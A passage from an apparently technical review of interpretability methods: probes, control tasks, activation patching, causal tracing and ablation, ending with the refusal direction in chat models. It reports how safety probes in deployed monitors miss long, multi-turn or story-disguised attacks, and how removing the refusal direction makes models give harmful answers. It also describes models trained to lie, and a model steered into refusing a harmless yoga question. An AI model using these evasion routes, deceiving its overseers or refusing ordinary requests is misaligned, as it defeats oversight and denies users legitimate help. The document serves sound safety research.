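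| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | Accurate (88%) |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | Evasive (59%) |

Nobody could guess the last column from the middle one. Like A and B, these models differ in what they do with the information.

### Removing the direction in four models

To find out whether the models use what the probes detect, Frank intervened. He took the average activation for sensitive prompts minus the average for controls, scaled this political direction to a vector $\hat{v}$ of length one, and changed the activations while the model was answering:

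$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

The intervention multiplies the value along the direction by $1 - \alpha$, so $\alpha = 1$ would remove it exactly. In the main experiment on Qwen3-8B, $\alpha$ ranged from 2 to 20. At 2, the value changes sign but keeps its size, and at 20 it has the opposite sign and is 19 times as large.

Frank concludes that this removed censorship in all four models he tested and produced accurate answers in three (GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini). But in a pooled sample of 32 answers per condition, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell only from 6 to 4. No answer substituted a wrong event. The refusal counts add little evidence, because DeepSeek had refused only 2 of 48 prompts beforehand, and Phi only 3. As a control, he also removed random directions and directions for sentiment and formality, which changed refusal rates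 by at most 8.3 percentage points.

The largest effect was in Qwen3-8B, where a direction computed from Tiananmen prompts cut refusal of such prompts from about 100% to zero. Frank had also used half of the test prompts to choose $\alpha$, and so repeated the test with ten separate prompts. The model refused none of those even without the intervention, so the repeat could not show a reduction. A direction computed from a wider range of topics lowered refusal only from 23.6% to about 18%.

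Qwen3-8B also invented facts. It moved the events of Tiananmen to Pearl Harbor and replaced the Hundred Flowers campaign, a political episode in 1950s China, with Waterloo. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave a wrong date, 19% were incoherent and 1% were accurate. The paper's headline figure of 72% invented answers seems to include vague filler. Frank infers that this model stores factual knowledge along the same direction as political sensitivity, but the errors could also come from general damage caused by pushing the activations too far. Intervening on a direction for refusal of harmful requests caused no wrong events, but this is evidence against general damage only if the push was equally large.

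The study's most useful contribution is a ranking of evidence for claims that a model "encodes" something:

1. A probe separates the training examples.
2. It also works on categories that it never saw in training.
3. Removing the direction changes the model's behaviour.
4. The way the model fails after removal shows what else the direction carried.

Only the first two are results of probing, and Frank says that most published probe studies stop at the first.

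### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Both controls behind this ranking are older than today's chatbots. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether the activations of ELMo, an early language model, encode parts of speech. For comparison, they built a control task that assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can solve this task only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task (a different measure from the selectivity of attention heads).

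A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, which uses random tags. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored about the same on parts of speech (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the control task, so its high part-of-speech score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Limiting the hidden layer to ten neurons barely changed part-of-speech accuracy but lowered control-task accuracy to 80.6%. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second, but the second was more selective.

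Researchers still use such controls and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Copying succeeds more often from early positions, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

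Control tasks show whether a probe has found something in the activations, and amnesic probing tests whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe on BERT, a model that predicts words in a sentence, and removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this until no new linear probe could beat guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

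A probe on BERT could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing. But removing that information did not make BERT's word prediction worse (94.2% accuracy, compared with 94.0% before). Removing coarse parts of speech lowered word prediction to 62%, while random removals left it at 90%. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt word prediction. The information was removed after BERT's last layer, so earlier layers may still use phrase boundaries.

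For grammatical relations, the removal method took out 738 directions from vectors with 768 entries, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the six tests, but could not repeat the one on phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. In two of the three, the random removals did more damage than the targeted ones. A newer method needs to remove only one direction per label. With it, removing 41 directions for grammatical relations lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%, which is much better evidence that BERT uses the information.

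### Whether probes hold up on new kinds of input

Probes for harmful requests can fail badly outside the datasets they were trained on. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven chat models, using one dataset of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets, but only 0 to 43% accurate on two other datasets of harmful requests. One probe for Gemma-3-27b classified every request in the HarmBench dataset as harmless.

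Further tests suggest that the probes had learned to detect phrasing more than harmful content. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original collections. The researchers then replaced only the harmful content of harmful requests, for example turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless versions. When the rewrite also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified most of the requests as harmless.

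These probes had mostly learned the style of one collection. The models may still represent harmfulness, because a classifier uses whatever difference most easily separates its training examples. If the training set paired harmful requests with harmless ones in the same style, a probe could no longer use style to tell them apart.

Deception is harder to label, because a false statement is a lie only if the model "believes" something else. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) therefore trained 13 models to state a hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. One model, for example, assumes that the user is female but says it has no information about the user's gender. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, three detectors, two of them probes, had median balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers, where 0.5 is chance) of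 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained models, these medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code that set the alarm threshold for an influential 2025 probe. Correcting the error lowered the share of lies the probe detected at a 1% false alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

Natarajan and colleagues tested deception probes on ten data sets and found no single probe that worked well on all of them. On one data set, the standard probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. However, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that probes can detect false answers from censored Chinese models effectively and with little compute. Developers trained that censorship into the weights, so probes can sometimes detect trained-in dishonesty too.

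Companies already use probes to monitor chatbots, which exposes the probes to far more varied input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks hidden in very long texts, because a few suspicious tokens hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands. A redesigned probe that uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens missed only 3% of the long ones. It still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of requests that another model had disguised as stories. The results informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in Gemini.

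*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. These results are good evidence that probes are useful in a safeguard, but they don't show how well a probe would work alone.

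More training data helps, but a probe can still do worse on text unlike its training data. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small recurrent probe, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, trained on over a million labelled passages. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations of the kind it was trained on, but only 78.7% of the isolated harmful requests in an outside benchmark at the same threshold.

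The training data also included conversations that other models had written, which the researchers replayed through the monitored model to obtain activations. A probe can evidently learn from activations that had no part in producing the behaviour. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors, small sets of extra weights that read the model's earlier computations, to predict whether a user's hint had changed the model's answer. Monitors trained on the original computations scored 0.96 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other monitors read the computations from a replay of the same conversation inside a single message, which the model processed differently, and scored 0.95 to 0.97.

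Most of the score therefore came from information that the model recovers whenever it reads the text. The original computations helped noticeably more in cases where rewording the question changed the model's behaviour, so those are the cases to test when a probe is meant to track a mechanism.

### What a probe result has to report

A reader can judge a probe result only if the study reports enough to rule out the simpler explanations for a high score:

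| What the study should report | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The number of examples and of dimensions, and accuracy on held-out data | The probe fitted its training examples by brute force |
| The result of the same procedure with shuffled labels or a control task | The probe is flexible enough to fit labels that mean nothing |
| Accuracy on topics, data sets and languages absent from training | The probe recognises the style of one collection |
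| The accuracy of a classifier that sees only word counts | Vocabulary alone gives the answer away |
| Errors on harmless requests that share the topic and wording of harmful ones | The probe detects dangerous subjects, not harmful requests |
| How the researchers chose the layer, token position and threshold | They tried many combinations and reported the best |

A probe's results should show missed cases and false alarms separately, each with a margin of error. If a probe gets 46 of 48 held-out prompts right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 86 to 99%.

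Testing a claim about refusal with a probe requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. If the model refuses every harmful request in the test set and answers every harmless one, the labels "harmful" and "refused" are identical, and the results can't show whether the probe detects harmfulness or refusal.

A probe that passes all these tests is evidence that a linear classifier can read information about harmfulness from the activations at one layer and position, for the kinds of input tested. A probe on Network B could pass them too. A linear probe that fails is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because the information may be at another position or in a form that no linear classifier can read. For example, if a network represented harm by two neurons being either both active or both inactive, and all four combinations were equally common,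 a linear probe could get at most three of the four right, while a small non-linear probe could get all four.

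## Activation patching and causal tracing, which test whether information is used

Probing cannot distinguish example network A from example network B, although A refuses harmful requests and B never does. The difference shows only when someone changes an activation and checks the output. Activation patching does this by copying an activation from one run into another. It tests the third claim on the ladder, that a component affects the behaviour. With suitable controls, it can also test the fourth, that the component does so because of the information it carries.

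### Three runs and one copied activation

The tester begins with two prompts that differ in the property under test and otherwise match, down to the number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experiment takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the network processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the tester saves its activations.
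2. In the corrupted run, it processes the Colosseum prompt.
3. In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the tester overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with the value from the clean run. Later layers then compute as usual from the altered value.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation affects the answer. The tester repeats the third run for every head or layer of interest and compares the results. A common measure, $m$, is the logit difference, which here is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". The normalised effect of a patch is

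$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. In a test of refusal, the clean prompt could be a harmful request, the corrupted prompt could be a matching harmless request, and $m$ could be the score of "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure".

In the example networks, $s$ can serve as the measure. Neuron 1's activation is 1 on the harmful input and 0 on the harmless one, so copying it from the harmful run into the harmless run sets it to 1, and copying it the other way sets it to 0.

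| Network | $s$, harmful input | Same, neuron 1 set to 0 | $s$, harmless input | Same, neuron 1 set to 1 | $E$ of setting it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (refuses) | −1 | −1 | 1 (refuses) | 1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | undefined |
| C | 3 (refuses) | 1 (refuses) | −1 | 1 (refuses) | 0.5 |

Inserting the activation causes refusal in A and C but not in B, which answers the question that the probe left open. (The formula gives 0/0 for B because both inputs produce the same output, so there is no difference to restore.) Neuron 1 is sufficient for refusal in both A and C, but necessary only in A, because C has a duplicate of it. Insertion alone would not reveal this difference.

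Copying the residual stream at all positions of one layer is a simple way to check such an experiment for errors. In a standard transformer, everything that later layers compute depends on that residual stream, so the effect has to be exactly 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove this for prompts of equal length. Copying a single position usually has a smaller effect. In one of their examples, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb, and copying either word's position at an early layer moved the model's verdict about half as far as copying the whole layer.

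### Causal tracing and the location of facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known use of patching, a search for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. The method, causal tracing, needs only one prompt. The researchers gave the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. They then reran the prompt with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", restored one saved activation at a time, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

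Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

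To test whether causal tracing had found where a model stores facts, researchers edited the weights there. A small, calculated change to one matrix in a middle MLP layer can insert a false fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right location.

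If causal tracing finds the layer where a fact is stored, editing the fact should work best at that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023). At layer 6, the usual choice for editing this model, facts with a stronger traced effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

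These two percentages exaggerate the failure somewhat. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing did little better with other editing methods or on other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. One of the better results came from an artificial task that copied the conditions of tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

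Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a subject accumulates over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. That conjecture fits Hase and colleagues' result better than the idea that each fact has one location.

Tracing therefore shows which activations carry information that affects the answer on a particular input, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Hase and colleagues still accept that MLP layers at the end of the subject's name play a part in recalling facts. However, the evidence no longer supports treating a successful edit as proof of where a fact was stored. Similarly, if changing one layer's weights stops a model from refusing, the refusal mechanism may still be somewhere else.

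### How the set-up changes the result

Part of the 2022 result also depended on the noise. Zhang and Nanda traced facts in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, once by adding noise to the subject and once by swapping it for a similar one. The effect of restoring MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swaps. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

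The researchers suspect that noise pushes the network into states that ordinary text never produces. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small and sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop", in which three attention heads copy the right name to the end. On ordinary sentences, these heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name. When the researchers added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names (26% and 21%). Restoring the earlier heads that direct these three brought back the full preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

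Swapping is therefore the better default, and Zhang and Nanda recommend it wherever a suitable partner exists. Noise does not always exaggerate, however, since swaps gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks. The case for swaps is even stronger for refusal, because noise on the key word of a harmful request removes the request's subject along with its harmfulness. The model may then stop refusing only because the request no longer makes sense.

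The choice of token also affects which heads patching finds. When the researchers swapped the second "John", they found only one of the three name-copying heads, but when they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every variant of the method found all three. Patching traces the effects of whatever differs between the two prompts, so if a harmful request and its partner differ in the verb, it may miss heads that respond to a dangerous noun.

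Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once, which makes weak effects look stronger. In Zhang and Nanda's tests, restoring five layers together produced a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each alone. Such a result describes the five layers jointly, so it does not show that the middle layer is responsible.

The result also depends on the output measure. Probability can miss components that work against the right answer. After a swap, the probability of the original name was already down to 0.03 on average, so a head that lowers it further can take away at most 0.03. One such head went undetected for this reason, but the logit difference revealed it. The logit difference is also unaffected by a head that raises the scores of both names equally. However, it can change a great deal without changing what the model writes, so a study of refusal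 should also count refusals. In network C, setting neuron 1 to 1 on the harmless input restores half of $s$ but all of the refusal.

When the tester removes a component instead of restoring one, they must replace its output, usually with zero, its average, or its value on another input. Suppose a network refuses when $2h_1 + 1.5h_4 - 2.5$ is above 0, where $h_1$ is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and $h_4$ is always 1. A harmful request scores 1 and a harmless one −1. Setting $h_4$ to zero lowers the harmful request's score to −0.5, so the network no longer refuses. But $h_4$ carries no information about harm, and replacing it with its average or its value on any other request changes nothing.

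### Compensation by later layers

Removing a component can also have a smaller effect than the component's contribution would suggest. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for single attention heads. They calculated how much a head's output adds to the score of the correct next token, replaced that output with the head's output on unrelated text, and compared the fall in the score with the fall expected from the head's contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3.

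They did this for every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text, and repeated it in other model families. Many heads in the later layers showed such compensation on average, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the missing head, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Because of this variation, no fixed correction, such as adding 70% to every measured effect, would work.

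Some of the compensation needs no other component to respond. Before computing the final scores, the network rescales the residual stream by dividing it by its size, a step that earlier formulas in this account left out. Removing a head's contribution usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges whatever remains:

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{head}$$

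$S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, and $\Delta\text{head}$ is the change in the head's own contribution. With a score of 15, a head contribution of 0.5, and $S/S' = 1.02$, removing the head changes the score by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the compensation to this step. Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier heads write, and cancel less when those heads write less. These neurons differ between prompts.

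The duplicate neuron in network C does not compensate in this sense, because its own output stays the same. A tester can separate the two cases by ablating a component while holding all later components at their values from the intact run. If the effect is larger than in an ordinary ablation, later components had been compensating. If it stays small, either a duplicate performs the same function or the component does little, and removing components in pairs can distinguish these possibilities. Holding later components fixed also hides any contribution the ablated component makes through them, so the tester needs to run the experiment both with and without holding them fixed.

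### Patching along a single direction

A whole attention head or layer may carry many features at once, so researchers often copy only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If $h$ is the activation in the run they want to change, $h_{\text{src}}$ the one they copy from, and $v$ a direction of length one, the patched activation is

$$h' = h + \big((h_{\text{src}} - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

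One way to find $v$ is distributed alignment search, which trains the direction until the patch produces the desired answer. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how such a search can succeed without finding anything the network uses.

Their smallest example takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Only the third value carries $x$ to the output, because the output ignores the first and the second is always 0. Suppose we patch from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. Copying the third value gives an output of 5, as it should. But patching along the direction halfway between the first two, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, also gives 5. The two hidden states differ by $(4,0,4)$, and the part of this difference along the direction is $(2,2,0)$. The patched state is therefore $(3,2,1)$,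 and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch has used a difference in the first value, which the output ignores, to change the second value, which never varies on real inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, again with sentences about Mary and John. They tried to make the model name the wrong person by patching in information about the order of the two names from another sentence.

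| What they copied | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in that activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after that layer | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in that stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
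| The same direction, without the part that the next matrix ignores | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, yet copying a single direction within it seemed to undo almost half of the model's preference for that answer. Most of that effect vanished when the ignored part of the direction was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect in the same test, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as real. They also think dormant routes explain why Hase and colleagues could edit a fact at almost any layer, since the edits they studied are nearly equivalent to patching along one direction.

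Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in their paper *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as a normal result of how networks spread information over many neurons. They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the three-value network, they removed the ignored part of the third value's direction, and the patch then gave 1.8 instead of 5.

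That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction then gives 5 too, because this network has only one output and the test turns every direction into the same one. The small example therefore cannot show whether the test works, so the evidence has to come from GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on GPT-2, where the suspicious direction changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right. They would count that as a failure to find anything. A preference can shrink by half without changing the answer, for example if one name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that several components often contribute to one signal and that three of this strength could together reverse the answer. Wu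 and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, in which the researchers learned a direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Researchers should learn a direction from many examples and test it on new ones.

Tanyel and Ayvaz have since shown where much of the excess comes from. They prove that when an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of copying the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of copying the whole. If the whole MLP activation has an effect of −8% and one direction has an effect of 46.7%, the rest must have an effect of about −55 percentage points. Training that rewards larger effects selects such directions. On film reviews, copying learned directions just before the output moved the verdicts of six small models 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire review did. When they instead trained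 the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared.

The tester should patch the whole activation first. If patching a learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, the excess is not further evidence that the network uses that direction. This comparison doesn't require deciding whether "illusion" is the right word, and it takes one more patched run per pair of prompts.

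### Neurons that pass the usual control

Researchers usually guard against accidental effects by repeating an intervention on randomly chosen components. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in a 2026 demonstration with Qwen3-32B. Given a riddle about *The Lion King*, the model output "Scar", but after Goodfire removed 18 selected neurons it output "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the output at "Scar". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examines how much such a demonstration establishes, using groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, so he could test them all.

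In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons whose removal hurt performance most. Setting all 12 to zero cut the answer margin (the right option's score minus the wrong option's) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The selected neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect. Zeroing the same neurons on ten new questions cut the margin by 24%. Most readers would take this as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

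Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin did not change. The activations had barely varied between questions, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Like $h_4$ in the invented example, these neurons supply a nearly constant signal that later layers depend on. Setting it to zero makes every answer worse, but there is no sign that the signal contains anything about Paris or Stockholm.

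A comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this, because random neurons usually matter less to begin with. The comparison that revealed it kept the same neurons and changed only the content of their activations. To test refusal this way, a tester would replace a candidate component's activations on a harmful request with those from other harmful requests and, separately, with those from harmless ones. If the component carries information about whether a request is harmful, the model should still refuse after the first replacement and be less likely to refuse after the second.

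In the second study, three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz also ran the first step as a separate question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from that run into the run on the full question. This made the models prefer the answer to the first step (Simba, in this example) in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activations of random neurons never did.

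Much smaller groups were often enough. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest group had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. Two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone in 3 of 10 cases in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Such pairs were much more common when the model only narrowly preferred the right answer to begin with, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for a narrow preference after seeing some of the data. He also identified the separate groups from the scores, without checking what the models would write.

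Copying from an unrelated two-step question again controls for content. It lowered the margin by 85 to 92% of its original size, depending on the model, compared with 152 to 189% for the matching first step. A reduction above 100% changes the preferred answer. Roughly half of the apparent transfer was therefore disruption that any mismatched content would cause. The other half depended on the content, whereas the results for the capital-city neurons did not establish such a dependence.

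These are pilot results, with about ten questions per model and one random group for each. The experiments did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, and a larger model may behave differently. Still, the results show that one group can change an answer even when other groups could change it too. The same problem arises with whole circuits.

### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

Directions need a separate control, because the procedure that finds them can pick out influential directions regardless of what the labels mean. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, built such a control to study self-explanation. He gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The added sentence raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models. When he asked the models why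 they had chosen it, they rarely mentioned the expert. This left open whether the hint still influences the computation that produces the explanation.

Eftekharizadeh computed directions in the residual stream that distinguish which option the hint named. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions explained about 95% of the variation between held-out matched prompts, a strong result for a probe. He then removed the relevant direction from the activation at the end of the question and measured how much the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the change caused by naming a different option in the hint).

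The effect was 0.0028, or about 0.28% of that change. It was small but statistically clear, and it exceeded the effect of random directions drawn to match the typical spread of the model's activations. Eftekharizadeh also ran the whole fitting procedure on scrambled labels, so that the resulting direction could not represent the hinted option. Removing this direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, which failed the rule he had fixed in advance that the share be clearly below half.

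Most of the effect therefore came from something other than the identity of the hinted option. The comparison is imperfect because scrambling also changes which pairs of options the procedure compares. This intervention gives no good evidence that explanations use the hint, but it does not rule out that they do. Even if the control had passed, an effect of 0.28% would have indicated very little influence.

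He applied the same reasoning to whole activations. Copying activations from the answering stage into the explanation stage changed the prediction by 0.194 when they came from a run with the original hint, and by 0.189 when they came from a run whose hint named another option. The second result shows that almost any donor run would have had a similar effect, so only the 0.005 difference, not the first number alone, is evidence about whether the activations carried the hint.

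A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test with scrambled labels when Eftekharizadeh replaced the value along the direction instead of removing it. But he also found that edits along the real direction moved the activation nearly three times as far as those for scrambled labels and about twelve times as far as those for random directions. All the directions had length one, but the activations varied more along some than along others. He reports the pass with the caveat that the larger edits could explain the larger effect. In the 3B model, removing the real and the scrambled direction involved edits of similar size, which makes the failure there easier to interpret.

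The same method can test a claim that a direction represents harmfulness. The tester shuffles the labels "harmful" and "harmless" many times, fits a new direction each time, and repeats the intervention with edits of equal size. The evidence for the claim is how much the real direction's effect exceeds the effects of the shuffled ones.

### Which control answers which objection

The table lists common inferences from ablation and patching, the most frequent competing explanation for each, and a control that can rule out that explanation.

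| Inference | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating these neurons changes the answer, so they matter more than others | Ablating any group of that size would do the same | Ablate many random groups of the same size in the same layers |
| Setting a component to zero stops refusal, so it carries information about harm | Later layers need its nearly constant output | Replace its activation with values from other harmful requests and from harmless ones |
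| Ablating a component changes little, so it plays no part | A duplicate does the same job, or later layers compensate | Ablate components in combination, and repeat with later components held fixed |
| Restoring an activation after noise brings back the answer, so the network normally relies on it | The noise put the network into an unusual state | Swap the key words for similar ones instead of adding noise |
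| Copying an activation from a harmful request causes refusal, so harmfulness was transferred | Any foreign activation disturbs the output in this way | Copy from a harmless request of the same length and compare the two effects |
| Patching a learned direction changes the answer, so the network uses that direction | Training found a route that is normally inactive | Copy the whole activation, test on new examples, and drop the part that the next matrix ignores |
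| Removing a fitted direction does more than removing a random one, so the labelled property matters | The fitting procedure finds influential directions for any labels, or the edit was larger | Fit directions to scrambled labels and compare the sizes of the edits |
| This group of neurons changes the answer, so it is the mechanism | A separate group can do the same | Test subsets of the group, and search for others that share no neuron with it |
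| Editing these weights changes the behaviour, so the mechanism is there | The edit overrides a mechanism elsewhere | Make the same kind of edit at other layers |

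## What has been found about the refusal of harmful requests

The best-studied candidate for a mechanism that stops harmful output is a direction in the residual stream of chat models. Removing this direction stops most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless ones. Researchers broadly agree on these effects but disagree about how much of the mechanism the direction captures.

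### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the instruction. The candidate direction at each layer and position is the difference between two averages:

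$$r = \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}(h) - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}(h)$$

If the average activation were $(3, 1)$ for harmful instructions and $(1, 1)$ for harmless ones, $r$ would be the difference, $(2, 0)$. For each model, the researchers chose from many candidate directions the one that most affected refusal on separate validation prompts without changing much else. Because they selected the direction for its effect on those prompts, only results on new prompts count as evidence of that effect.

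On 100 new harmful instructions, the intact models refused nearly every time. Refusal rates fell when the researchers removed the direction from the residual stream at every layer and token, and a separate classifier judged many of the answers harmful. Adding the direction at a single layer raised refusal rates on harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to answer a question about the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The pre-registered test by He and colleagues later confirmed the effect of removal in five models.

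Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Necessity holds on average and for ordinary requests, but their data include an exception. With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B gave harmful responses to 62.9% of 159 test requests when it had no system prompt, but to 4.4% when it had its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content. The researchers suggest that removing the direction disables the refusal learned in training but not the ability to follow instructions. A model can therefore avoid harmful answers without the direction when its input tells it to.

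Adding the vector is also sufficient to cause refusal. It is less clear what the vector contains. The models refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages combines harmfulness, subject matter and the intention to decline. The result therefore reaches the third step of the ladder but leaves open whether the effect depends on harmfulness, which is the fourth step.

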